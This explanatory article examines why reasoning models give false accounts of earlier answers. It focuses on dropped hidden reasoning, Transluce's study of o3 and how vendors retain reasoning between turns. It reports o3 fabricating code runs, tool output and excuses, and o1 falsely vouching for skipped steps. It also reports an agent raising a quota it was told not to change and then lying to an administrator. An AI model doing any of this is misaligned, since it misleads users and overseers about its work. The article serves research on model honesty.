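# Dropped reasoning and confabulated explanations in multi-turn chats

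## Hidden reasoning, later turns and made-up explanations

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working text before it answers. Users often ask such a model how it reached an answer, and its explanation is sometimes false. One proposed cause is that many chat systems remove the working text before the next user message arrives, so the model has to explain its answer without that text.

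A user types "What is 48 × 25? Just the number, please." Before answering, the model writes out reasoning that the user never sees. In it, the model considers two methods. The first is to multiply 48 by 100 and divide by 4, since 25 is a quarter of 100. The second is to round 48 up to 50, multiply by 25 to get 1,250, and subtract the two extra 25s. The model uses the second method and replies "1,200". The user then asks "How did you work that out?", and the model replies "I multiplied 48 by 100 to get 4,800, then divided by 4."

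The arithmetic in that reply is correct, but the model got the answer a different way. The user cannot notice this because both methods give 1,200. If the system discards the working after each answer, the model cannot check its reply either.

| Text | User | Model, answering the first question | Model, answering the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 48 × 25?" | Has it | Has it | Has it |
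| The working, with the choice of rounding | Does not have it | Has it | Does not have it |
| "1,200" | Has it | Writes it | Has it |
| "How did you work that out?" | Has it | Not yet sent | Has it |

By the second question, the model has only the text that the user has, plus any standing instructions from a developer. It can solve the multiplication again, but the new working is weak evidence of how it reached the first answer.

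### What the model has to go on

The model worked out "1,200" in its hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide, this reasoning usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), depending on the problem. OpenAI does not release the raw text, but developers can request a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, describes a similar arrangement in which developers get either a summary or an empty field, and no setting returns the original. A separate model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. So a user who reads the summaries may have better evidence about an earlier answer than the model has when it explains that answer.

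A turn is one user message and everything the model produces in response, which can involve several steps. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model reasons and calls a weather service, the service returns a temperature, and the model writes a sentence for the user. All of this is a single turn, and the hidden reasoning has to stay available throughout because the model is still building the same response. The problem in the multiplication example starts when the user begins a new turn with a follow-up question, meaning one that asks how or why the model produced an earlier answer.

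A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. Training gives the model general knowledge, but it keeps no memory of a particular conversation between requests. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history every time. Both companies also offer to store the conversation and assemble the text for the developer, but the model still has to process it all again, and OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input in a stored chain.

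According to Anthropic's guide, the earlier assistant messages in a request need not have come from Claude, since a developer can write them by hand. If a developer had typed "1,200" into the history, no working would ever have existed. But if the hidden reasoning is missing in both cases, the context for "How did you work that out?" would be the same as in the example, and the model would have no basis for replying differently.

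Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, put this dependence into a formula. For a chat model that works only from the visible conversation, the reply *y* follows a probability distribution

*y* ~ π(· | *H*, *x*),

where *H* is the visible history and *x* is the new user message. Hidden reasoning from earlier turns does not appear in it. Now take two runs of the multiplication example, one in which the model rounded and one in which it used the quarter of 100. *H* and *x* are the same in both runs, so the distribution of explanations is the same too. The explanation can be right in one run or in the other, but it cannot track the difference between them.

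### Four kinds of answer to a follow-up question

The reply about multiplying by 100 is a confabulated explanation, meaning a specific, plausible but false account of how the model produced an earlier answer, given without a record to base it on. The term comes from the study of memory disorders. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. Asked how he could then have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also false, but he was sincere. Cases like this fit a definition that Bortolotti quotes from the psychologists Max Coltheart and Martha Turner, in which a person has no access to the answer to a question, answers anyway instead of saying "I don't know", and does not mean to deceive.

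Healthy people also make up explanations for their behaviour. In a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When the experimenters asked why, the shoppers cited softness or colour and did not mention position. In Nisbett and Wilson's interpretation, the shoppers never had access to the cause of their choice, whereas Henry once had the facts and lost them. The multiplication example resembles Henry's case. The difference between the two cases matters in practice because preserving a record can help only if one existed.

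*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea to language models and suggests that a model asked for an explanation produces statistically probable text without access to the causes it describes. This claim is broader than the one about discarded reasoning because, if it holds generally, a model might explain its answers falsely even when all of its earlier reasoning is in the context.

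Concealment is giving a false or incomplete account when the true reason is available to the model. Suppose the chat system had kept the working, so that the rounding route was still in the context at the second question, and the model had again replied, "I multiplied 48 by 100 to get 4,800, then divided by 4." The same reply would now count as concealment, and a reader could only tell by knowing what was in the context.

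Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report real answers of this kind in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They worked with three models whose reasoning is open to outsiders. In the hidden reasoning, they planted a sentence telling the model to leave Albert Einstein out of a list of great scientists because he was human and the model hated humans. Then they asked why Einstein was missing. One reply acknowledged "a highly unprofessional, emotionally charged instruction" in the model's private reasoning, which the model could hardly have described unless it could still read the planted text. Another reply presented the omission as an editorial choice and began to explain that Einstein tends to overshadow other scientists. Hao and colleagues counted only the first as disclosing the planted reason.

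The definition of concealment does not require a motive, though the word may suggest one. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) likewise defines deception by the misrepresentation and its likely effect on the recipient, on the grounds that researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. It also distinguishes deception from confabulation. If a model overlooks a relevant line in a long context and gives another reason, that counts as concealment here, even if it was an honest mistake.

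Reconstruction means inferring what the earlier reasoning probably was from the question and the visible answer. In the example, a correct reconstruction would be "I probably rounded 48 up to 50, got 1,250 and took off 50." The model has no more evidence for this than for the false version, so it is right by luck. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by the lack of evidence, regardless of truth, because someone without the evidence may still be right by accident. That seems sensible for human cases. With language models, however, it helps to separate the accounts that happen to be true from the false ones, since users rely on the content and an experimenter who has saved the hidden reasoning can check it.

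Reconstruction succeeds more often when the method is more predictable. Suppose the model takes the rounding route in 70% of runs and the quarter-of-100 route in the other 30%. If it always names rounding when asked, it is right 70% of the time. If it instead names a route at random in the same proportions, it is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of runs. No policy based on the visible text alone can beat 70%. Where nearly every run uses the same method, a model with no record of its reasoning could still name the method correctly almost every time, so high accuracy does not by itself establish that the model had access to that reasoning.

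The remaining option is for the model to admit that the record is missing: "I no longer have the working for that answer. You can get 1,200 by taking 50 × 25 and subtracting 50, but I can't tell whether I did it that way." This gives the user a usable method without claiming that the model used it. The reply would be false if the model still had the working in its context.

"How did you work that out?" can be a request for an account of what the model did or for a justification of the answer, which complicates all four. Bortolotti raises the same doubt about the stockings study, where some shoppers may have thought the experimenters wanted a good reason for the choice rather than its cause. For someone who only wants to see why 48 × 25 makes 1,200, the route through 4,800 (48 × 100 ÷ 4) is a good answer. It misleads only as a report of what the model did. An experiment on confabulated explanations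 therefore needs a question that clearly asks how the model reached its answer, or it will count helpful justifications as confabulations.

### The hypothesis in three links

The hypothesis that discarded reasoning causes such inventions, which the research lab Transluce put forward in April 2025, is easier to test when one takes it apart:

1. When the follow-up question arrives, the hidden reasoning from the earlier turn is absent from the context.
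2. Because of that absence, the model lacks the information it would need to report how it produced the answer.
3. Lacking the information, the model invents a specific account instead of saying that it has no record.

Whether a model's earlier reasoning is missing from later turns depends on the software. One can check this for a given model and product by reading the documentation or inspecting the text that reaches the model, without asking the model. The answer can change over time, and OpenAI and Anthropic both now keep earlier reasoning by default on many of their models.

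Whether the model lacks information it needs once its hidden reasoning is gone depends on the conversation. If the user in the example had asked for the steps along with the number, the visible answer would contain them, and little would be lost with the hidden text. At the other extreme is Hangman, the main case Baldelli and colleagues use, in which the host picks a secret word and must not reveal it. If a model picks the word in its hidden reasoning and the system then discards that reasoning, the model has to answer guesses in the next turn about a word it no longer has. Games like this isolate the loss of information, but they measure whether a model stays consistent with an earlier choice rather than how it explains one.

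For restored reasoning to explain an answer, the discarded text must also have contained the real reason. Hao and colleagues found that sentences planted in hidden reasoning change the final answer, which is good evidence that the text affects the outcome, but not that it records everything that does. If a model leaned towards the last option in a list, much as the shoppers leaned towards the rightmost stockings, and never wrote that down, restoring its reasoning would not show why it chose that option.

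A model that can't see its earlier reasoning could say so, so the missing reasoning doesn't fully explain why it makes up an account. Some further factor has to lead it to produce a specific story, such as training that rewards confident and complete answers, and that factor might operate just as strongly when the model can see its reasoning. Researchers could test this by running the same conversation with and without the earlier reasoning, asking the same follow-up question, and comparing the replies with the saved reasoning. If removing the reasoning causes the invention, false accounts should be clearly more common in the runs without it. If they are about as common in both, the removal is not the cause, even though the model may well be ignorant of its earlier reasoning.

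## The 2025 study of o3 that proposed this cause

The hypothesis comes from *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce published in April 2025. They tested a pre-release version of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, and found that it often claimed to have done things it could not have done, such as running a program, and defended these claims when users questioned them. They suggested several causes, including discarded reasoning.

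### How Transluce tested the models

Human testers chatting with o3 first noticed that it described code it claimed to have run, although it had no tool for running code. Transluce then automated the search, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to play the user and try to elicit similar false claims. Claude also graded the finished conversations for severity from 1 to 5, and Transluce counted a grade of 4 or more as a successful attempt to elicit a false claim.

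The comparison covered three reasoning models (o3, o1 and o3-mini) and two models that answer without hidden reasoning (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). Transluce ran 400 conversations with each model in which Claude had no examples to follow, and another 500 per model (2,000 for o3) in which it did. According to Transluce's announcement, the reasoning models falsely claimed more often than the GPT models that they had used a code tool. The newsletter writer thezvi reprinted the announcement at length in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*.

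Testing the models without a code tool made grading much easier, because any claim to have run code had to be false and the grader did not need to see the hidden reasoning. A claim such as "I ruled out the small primes first" would have been far harder to grade, since o3 might have done that in its hidden reasoning.

Transluce also used Docent, its software for finding patterns in large sets of transcripts, to search the conversations. In 71 of them, o3 claimed that it could run code on its own laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copy the numbers into its answer. TechSpot reported that in one version the laptop was a 2021 MacBook Pro. Transluce counted 352 instances in which o3 made up detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. This count comes closest to measuring the invented excuses discussed here, although a model can also offer such a justification in its first answer, before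 anyone questions it.

Neither count measures how often o3 did this in ordinary use, because the investigator was trying to make it happen. But *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes ordinary chats in which models presented invented output as the result of running code, or falsely claimed to have opened a link or set a reminder. Some users noticed the invention and confronted the model, while others did not challenge it.

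### The prime-number conversation

In Transluce's best-known example, a user asked o3 for a random prime number and then challenged the one it gave. The model replied that there was "overwhelming statistical evidence" that the number was prime. When the user pressed further, o3 said that it had checked the number with SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and displayed the program's output along with performance figures. It had not run any program, so it had made up both the output and the figures.

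The number was in fact divisible by 3, which is easy to check by hand because a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Instead of admitting that it had never run any code, o3 blamed a typing error. It said that it had generated a real prime but lost it in a clipboard glitch, and that it could not provide the original number because it had already closed the interpreter (the program that runs Python code).

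These excuses are plausible partly because a human programmer could give any of them truthfully. They differ in what the model would have needed to avoid them.

| Claim by o3 | What could have shown o3 that it was false |
|---|---|
| The number is prime | The digits of the number |
| There is overwhelming statistical evidence for this | The earlier hidden reasoning, if it contained no such test |
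| SymPy confirmed it | The absence of a code tool |
| The number in the answer was a typing error | The earlier hidden reasoning, which might show the number o3 had settled on |
| A clipboard glitch lost the real prime | The absence of a clipboard |
| The interpreter is now closed | The absence of an interpreter |

o3's claim of a typing error best supports the hypothesis. If o3 had chosen one number in its hidden reasoning and written another in its answer, only the reasoning could reveal the mistake. Without it, o3 could not rule out a copying error, but it still had no grounds for claiming one. The clipboard and the interpreter would have been fictional whatever the reasoning contained.

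### The argument about discarded reasoning

At the time of the study, OpenAI's software removed the hidden reasoning of its o-series models, which include o1, o3-mini and o3, before each new turn. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a model asked about an earlier action may then lack the information to report it truthfully, and that it has to come up with a plausible explanation when users press it.

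The authors offered this explanation as a hypothesis. They said that the missing reasoning contributes to the fabrications and to the way o3 doubled down on them. They named several other possible causes, including training that rewards a correct final answer however the model reached it. They also proposed testing models with and without their earlier reasoning.

The argument is stronger for o3 than for a model that reasons only in words. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report released with them in April 2025, these models use tools during their hidden reasoning. For example, they might crop an image or run Python before replying to the user. thezvi notes that ChatGPT could also run Python without showing it to the user. So a released o3 might have run code to produce an answer that looks like a guess. If the system removed the tool calls along with the reasoning,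 the model could not determine from the visible conversation whether it had run code or guessed.

This helps explain how o3 might assume that it had used code for an earlier answer, but it does not fully excuse the SymPy claim. Developers normally declare the available tools in the context, and a model that finds no code tool there has good reason to doubt that it ran any code. The laptop claim is even harder to explain this way, since no version of o3 had a laptop.

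### What the results can support

The study is good evidence that o3 misreported its own actions, but much weaker evidence about why, partly because of how Transluce scored the conversations. A conversation could count as a success for the investigator if it contained a false claim anywhere. Suppose one model falsely claims to have run code in 30 of 100 first answers and admits it whenever the user objects, while another makes the same 30 claims and defends each one with a new story. If the grader rates the original claims at 4 or more, both models score 30%, even though the hypothesis is about the difference between them.

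Dropped reasoning can only help to explain what o3 said about earlier turns, such as the story of the typing error. It cannot be the cause when o3 says in its first answer that it has run a program, because there is no earlier turn. It also cannot be the cause of a new claim in a later turn about something o3 supposedly did in that same turn.

Losing the reasoning could still make matters worse once the first answer contains a false claim, because the claim stays in the visible history while the reasoning that might expose it disappears. At the next question, o3 would have its own statement that it had run the code and nothing from its reasoning to contradict it. This seems to me the most convincing form of the hypothesis, but the scores cannot be used to test it either.

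GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have no hidden reasoning to lose, so if the hypothesis is right, they should invent fewer stories about earlier turns than the o-series models. They did make fewer false claims overall, but this does not settle whether the hypothesis is right, because OpenAI also trained the o-series differently, with large-scale reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) on hidden reasoning. The o-series models' higher rate of false claims could come from that training, from the loss of earlier reasoning, or from both.

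Daniel Johnson, one of the study's authors, reported evidence against missing information as the cause. In a follow-up, which thezvi quotes, he wrote that the summary of o3's reasoning showed the model planning to tell the truth, but it then made something up anyway. In such a case, the model had the truth in its context when it wrote the reply, so the reply was concealment rather than confabulation. Johnson doesn't say how often this happened, and a summary can misstate the reasoning it condenses, so his remark casts doubt on the proposed cause but doesn't refute it.

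Similar behaviour appears even when no reasoning has been dropped. In an undated post, Halstead and Westover describe asking reasoning models to run a short program exactly as written and then, in the same message, to say whether they had skipped any steps. The program searches for the factors of 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407, by trying one divisor after another. In one example, o3-mini's reasoning summary suggested that the model had taken shortcuts, noticed that this broke the instructions and decided to tell the user that it had not taken any.

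They then gave five versions of the prompt to o1 and its predecessor, o1-preview, with about 30 attempts at each. o1 falsely vouched for its work 123 times and admitted the problem 3 times, while o1-preview falsely vouched for its work 61 times and admitted the problem 60 times. The remaining attempts either made no clear claim or hit usage limits. The prompts were peculiar, and Halstead and Westover themselves wonder whether models take a request for thousands of manual checks as an invitation to pretend. Still, each model gave its account in the same turn as the work, with its reasoning available.

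OpenAI's system card describes a case closer to a follow-up question. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave an agent 100 computing credits for a task that needed more and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual usage, it replied that it had stayed within the original limit and gave a false explanation for its success. An agent's actions often stay in its context. If the quota change did, restoring the agent's hidden reasoning would have given it no new information about what it had done.

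### Responses and later work

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the argument about discarded reasoning. Its system card reports that o3 hallucinated at a rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said that more research was needed to understand the cause. These figures measure factual knowledge, so they do not measure what Transluce found. The card's list of outside groups that assessed the models before release does not include Transluce.

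Press coverage combined the two findings. TechSpot reported the laptop story alongside OpenAI's hallucination figures. It also included a different suggestion from Chowdhury, that the reinforcement learning used for the o-series may amplify problems that later stages of training usually reduce. OpenAI's later paper *Why language models hallucinate* argues that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. That incentive would affect a model whether or not it could see its earlier reasoning.

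OpenAI did begin to measure deceptive behaviour more systematically, introducing a set of deception evaluations in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It was still running them for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, and by then had added further behaviours, including using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Evaluations like these can track whether newer models deceive users less often, but not why.

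No one seems to have repeated the Transluce study with and without the earlier reasoning. The closest later work is *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), whose full title links stronger reasoning to more "tool hallucination". In one of its tasks, the user's request calls for an external tool, but the model receives only the instruction that it is a helpful assistant. In a second task, the model has tools, but none are suitable. Both tasks measure whether a model invents or misuses a tool when it responds to a request, and neither asks it to explain an earlier turn.

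*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) shows that a model can start inventing results while it is still reasoning. The researchers trained a model only on worked examples that used a code tool, then gave it a competition mathematics problem without the tool. The model wrote a Python program in its reasoning, made up the output and used that output as evidence for its next step. It repeated this cycle more than 1,500 times, until it reached its limit of 81,920 tokens without an answer.

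Transluce had suspected something similar in o3. In its announcement, it suggests that pretending to use a code tool may improve accuracy on some training tasks, even if it confuses the model elsewhere. If o3 did this in its hidden reasoning, restoring that reasoning would not necessarily make its later accounts more honest. The model would see a program followed by what looks like real output, and could cite both as proof that it had run the code.

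## What chat systems keep and discard between turns

Since Transluce's study, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun returning earlier reasoning to many of their models by default. That reasoning can still be missing, so anyone investigating a false explanation first has to find out which rule applied to the model at the time.

### From a stored conversation to the model's context

A chat system stores a conversation as a list of items, such as user messages, visible answers, tool calls and their results. The list often includes the model's hidden reasoning too. Each time the model generates output, software first turns the list into a single text, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. The rule for this conversion is called the chat template. Companies that publish a model for others to run usually publish its template too, but OpenAI and Anthropic apply theirs on their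 own servers, so outsiders have to rely on the documentation.

Reasoning can be in the stored list without reaching the model. Under one setting of OpenAI's API (the interface developers' programs use to access its models), the reasoning stays in the request, but the server leaves it out of the text it gives the model. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes control as split between the developer's program, which keeps, edits or summarises the visible history, and the server, which controls whether earlier reasoning returns in the prompt.

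Both companies encrypt the reasoning they send to developers. A developer's program can't read the encrypted reasoning, but can send it back with the next request, and the server then decrypts it. Anthropic's encrypted copy contains the full reasoning, even when the developer sees only a summary or an empty field.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, use a notation that makes the possible rules easy to compare. Slightly adapted, it describes a conversation of *T* turns as

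*m* = ((*u*₁, *c*₁, *s*₁), …, (*u*ₜ, *c*ₜ, *s*ₜ), …, (*u*_T, *c*_T, *s*_T)),

where *u*ₜ is the user's message in turn *t*, *c*ₜ is the hidden reasoning, and *s*ₜ is the visible answer together with any actions and their results. If *A* is the set of turns that lose their reasoning, the deletion operator *D*_A changes each turn like this:

*D*_A(*m*)ₜ = (*u*ₜ, ∅, *s*ₜ) if *t* is in *A*, and (*u*ₜ, *c*ₜ, *s*ₜ) otherwise.

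The symbol ∅ means "nothing". Dropped reasoning is reasoning that the operator deletes from an earlier turn, and retained reasoning is what it leaves in place.

Suppose the multiplication example from the start continues for two more turns. After the model uses the rounding method and replies "1,200", the user asks "And 48 × 26?" The model reasons that this is 48 more than the previous answer and replies "1,248". The user then asks "How did you get the first number?" At that point, the model would see the following text under each of three possible rules.

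| Text | Keep all | Current turn only | Drop partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁: "What is 48 × 25? Just the number, please." | Present | Present | Present |
| *c*₁: the rounding method | Present | Missing | Missing |
| *s*₁: "1,200" | Present | Present | Present |
| *u*₂: "And 48 × 26?" | Present | Present | Present |
| *c*₂: one more 48 | Present | Missing | Present |
| *s*₂: "1,248" | Present | Present | Present |
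| *u*₃: "How did you get the first number?" | Present | Present | Present |

In the notation, *A* is empty when the system keeps everything, {1, 2} when it keeps only the current turn, and {1} when it drops partway. For dropping partway, Li and colleagues delete the reasoning from the first 40% of turns, rounded down, to match a system already in use. Here that is one turn. Under all three rules, the model can still write new reasoning, *c*₃, and use it while answering the last question.

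If the system keeps all the reasoning, the model can look up the rounding method. If it keeps only the current turn's reasoning, the model has to reconstruct the method from the visible history. If it drops the reasoning partway through the chat, it is harder to tell whether a record of the method survives, because *c*₂ might repeat something from *c*₁. A record survives if the model wrote "I rounded to 50 last time, so now I just add 48" in its second-turn reasoning, but not if it wrote only "1,200 + 48". An experimenter therefore has to read the remaining reasoning before concluding that the model had nothing to base its account on.

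The record of the model's tool use remains after the server deletes *c*ₜ. In another version of Anthropic's Paris weather example, the model reasons both before and after it calls the weather service. When the user sends another message, the server removes both pieces of reasoning on models that keep only the current turn's reasoning, but it keeps the call, the result and the answer. The model can still report that it looked up the weather, but it can't look up why it chose that service unless the answer mentions the reason.

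The deletion also leaves no visible gap. Anthropic, which calls pieces of hidden reasoning "thinking blocks", says the server processes the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there". Newer Claude models skip reasoning on some simple requests, and the resulting text looks the same as text whose reasoning was deleted. Both companies can report removals to the developer, but these reports come with the model's response, too late to warn the model before it answers.

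### How the defaults changed

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out in September 2024 and lost its reasoning after each turn. The forum thread *Responses API Context Management* quotes an OpenAI tutorial from that period, which said that reasoning from an older turn would not reach the model even if the developer included it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide still described the same default in June 2026, when its main example was GPT-5.5. User messages and visible answers carried over from one step to the next without the reasoning.

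The default changed with GPT-5.6. Developers can now control the rule through a setting called `reasoning.context`, which has three values:

- `current_turn` gives the model only the reasoning from the turn in progress.
- `all_turns` also gives it any compatible reasoning available from earlier turns.
- `auto` uses the model's default, as does leaving the setting out.

According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-5.6 defaults to `all_turns` and earlier models default to `current_turn`. OpenAI recommends `all_turns` when a task's goals and assumptions stay stable, and `current_turn` when the earlier reasoning no longer matters. It says `all_turns` can improve work across turns and make caching (reuse of earlier computation) more efficient, but does not claim that it makes the model's explanations more accurate.

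Some older models can also use earlier reasoning if a developer requests it. In the forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer reports that GPT-5.4 accepted `all_turns` while GPT-5.2 rejected it. The test dates from August 2026 at the latest. So the context of a GPT-5.4 conversation could have included earlier reasoning, although the default was to drop it.

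OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists reuse of earlier reasoning among the features that GPT-6 models carry over from GPT-5.6. As of November 2026, OpenAI's reasoning guide confirms that GPT-6.1 Sol supports `all_turns` but does not name a default for the GPT-6 family. It says that models released before GPT-5.6 drop earlier reasoning by default, which suggests that GPT-6 models keep it by default. Developers can check each response to see which mode the model used.

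This setting also makes it easier to run the test that Transluce proposed, because a researcher working with GPT-5.6 could change only `reasoning.context` before the follow-up question. One of OpenAI's code samples is already close to this test. It prompts a model to find a bug in a program and then, with `all_turns` on, to fix the bug and explain the change. The main obstacle is that the researcher would have to check the explanations against a summary instead of the raw reasoning.

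Anthropic changed whether reasoning from earlier turns is kept by default one model at a time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first Opus model to keep reasoning from all earlier turns. Sonnet 4.6 followed in February 2026. The smaller Haiku models dropped it up to and including Haiku 4.5, but Haiku 5.5 keeps it, as do all the Fable and Mythos models. For a time, a developer who switched from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 would therefore lose earlier reasoning by default, perhaps without noticing. Developers can override the default in either direction.

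Some descriptions of Anthropic's rule are out of date or too broad. In a guide to context windows published during the Claude 4.6 period, Anthropic told developers that its API automatically removed reasoning from previous turns, with no exception for Opus. Li and colleagues also list Anthropic as removing it in their comparison of providers. These descriptions are correct for Sonnet 4.5 but not for Opus 4.5. A researcher who relied on them could blame Opus 4.5's false explanations on missing reasoning when that reasoning was still in its context.

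According to the same comparison, Google's Gemini models attach encrypted "thought signatures" to their output. The API does not check for signatures from old turns, although Google warns that results may get worse without them. DeepSeek returns its reasoning as plain text, ignores it if a developer sends it back, and advises developers to discard it. The entries for Google and DeepSeek may be out of date, as the one for Anthropic is.

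When anyone can run a model, whether its reasoning carries over between turns can depend on the operator. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts such models, distinguishes "interleaved" thinking, which lasts until the next user message, from "preserved" thinking, which carries over. The chat templates for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 have a switch for this, so two websites that offer the same Qwen model could give it different contexts. Fireworks AI advises operators to use the rule the model was trained with.

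| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Dropped by default | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | Retained by default | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 family | Retention supported, default not stated | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku through 4.5 | Dropped by default | Anthropic, November 2026 |
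| Claude Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos | Retained by default | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Gemini | No check for signatures from old turns | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Ignored if sent back | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
| Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 | Depends on a switch | Fireworks AI, 2026 |

### ChatGPT, Claude.ai and other products

These rules apply to developers using an API. Products such as ChatGPT manage conversations with their own software, which may follow different rules. OpenAI said in July 2026 that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex retain reasoning from earlier turns.

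Anthropic has been less specific. According to its help article *Preserved thinking*, Claude.ai and the agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork handle the reasoning themselves, so users don't need to do anything. That does not establish how much reasoning these products keep in a long conversation. According to Anthropic's guide from the Claude 4.6 period, chat products such as Claude.ai can also remove the oldest material first once a conversation gets long. The model could then lose the original question and answer along with the reasoning.

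Users of these products can't inspect the text that reaches the model. If someone posts a screenshot of ChatGPT inventing a story about an earlier answer, the likely explanation depends heavily on the date and the model. A reasoning model had probably lost its earlier reasoning in April 2025 but probably still has it in late 2026, so a false story from the later date is more likely to be concealment than confabulation.

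### How reasoning still goes missing

Retention by default works only if the reasoning gets back to the server. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a developer who doesn't use OpenAI's storage has to resend every item of the model's output, including the encrypted reasoning. A program that resends only the messages shown on screen will lose the reasoning, even with `all_turns` on.

OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, makes it hard to keep reasoning between turns, because its message history contains the visible conversation but not the hidden reasoning. OpenAI still supports Chat Completions for several GPT-6 models but recommends the newer Responses API. An application written in 2024 could therefore switch to a 2026 model and still drop reasoning between turns.

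Storage limits can have the same result. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, although responses attached to a stored conversation last longer. Suppose a customer returns to a support chat after six weeks and asks, "Why did you recommend that one?" The stored response has expired, so the company's program rebuilds the chat from the messages in its own database, which include the recommendation but not the model's reasoning behind it.

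Other losses come from faults and oversights in the program. Anthropic sometimes redacts part of the reasoning for safety and returns it as a separate type of item. A program that sends back only the ordinary type silently discards the redacted part. According to a July 2026 reply in the forum thread *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed in BYOK*, the code editor Cursor did not reliably return earlier reasoning for people who used their own API key. The reply gave no date for a fix. Because of a fault, Claude Code also dropped reasoning that it should have kept.

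Services that pass requests between several model companies can also lose reasoning. One company's server generally can't use another's encrypted reasoning, and Li and colleagues report that these services commonly strip all of it to be safe.

#### Changing models

A model may be unable to use another model's reasoning, even when the same company makes both. OpenAI allows models to share reasoning only within a model family, so a conversation that switches from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 continues without the earlier reasoning. Switching to a less capable model in the same family can also remove it.

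When a chat switches models, Anthropic's rules let Claude Fable 5.1 use reasoning from Opus 5.5, but don't let Opus 5.5 use reasoning from Fable 5.1. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, explains that the server leaves the unreadable reasoning out of the request without changing the stored conversation. If the user switches back to Fable 5.1, the model can use its earlier reasoning again, provided that the developer's program kept it.

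Sometimes the model changes without the user choosing to switch. If a Claude model refuses a request, the developer's system may pass it to a fallback model, and no permitted fallback model can read the refusing model's reasoning. Other systems use a router, software that selects a model for each message. Suppose a router sends "Which of these three database designs should I use?" to Fable 5.1 and then "How did you decide?" to Opus 5.5. The earlier answer looks like Opus 5.5's own in the chat history, but Opus 5.5 never compared the designs. If it replies "I ruled out the second one because it was slow", it is wrongly claiming Fable 5.1's decision as its own, and the reason it gives may also be wrong.

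These losses used to be easier to notice. In an earlier forum thread, *Switching model with Responses API breaks multi-shot context*, a developer who sent stored reasoning to a model without hidden reasoning got an error and an instruction to remove it. OpenAI's server now leaves out incompatible reasoning and continues, with no sign to the user that anything is missing.

#### Edited histories and different accounts

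In 2026, Anthropic introduced rules, which it calls preserved thinking, that restrict when a model can use its earlier reasoning. Each piece of reasoning is valid only if all the text before it is unchanged, including the developer's instructions, the list of tools and earlier messages. If the developer's program changes any of that text, the request fails with an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the server drop the affected reasoning instead.

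For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Two developers could therefore run the same program on Opus 5.5 and get different results if only one of their accounts was created before that date.

Anthropic introduced the check to hinder unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs, especially its reasoning. It argues that the resulting model could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse, such as help with cyberattacks. OpenAI gives broadly the same reason for its own removal rules and added a similar check on edited histories with GPT-6.2. OpenAI's check is more lenient in that deleting whole items doesn't trigger it if the remaining items are unchanged.

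Ordinary software can fail these checks too. An application that puts the current time in its standing instructions changes the start of the conversation with every request. On a Claude model that enforces the rule, all the reasoning from earlier turns would fail the check. Rewriting the tool list to add a tool mid-conversation has the same effect, so Anthropic now offers a way to change tools without altering the earlier text.

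Developers sometimes have good reason to delete reasoning, such as when a user pastes a password into the chat and the developer wants to remove it from the stored history. Anthropic advises also removing all reasoning written after the password first appears, since the model may have repeated it there. If the password was in the first message, this removes all the reasoning in the conversation so far.

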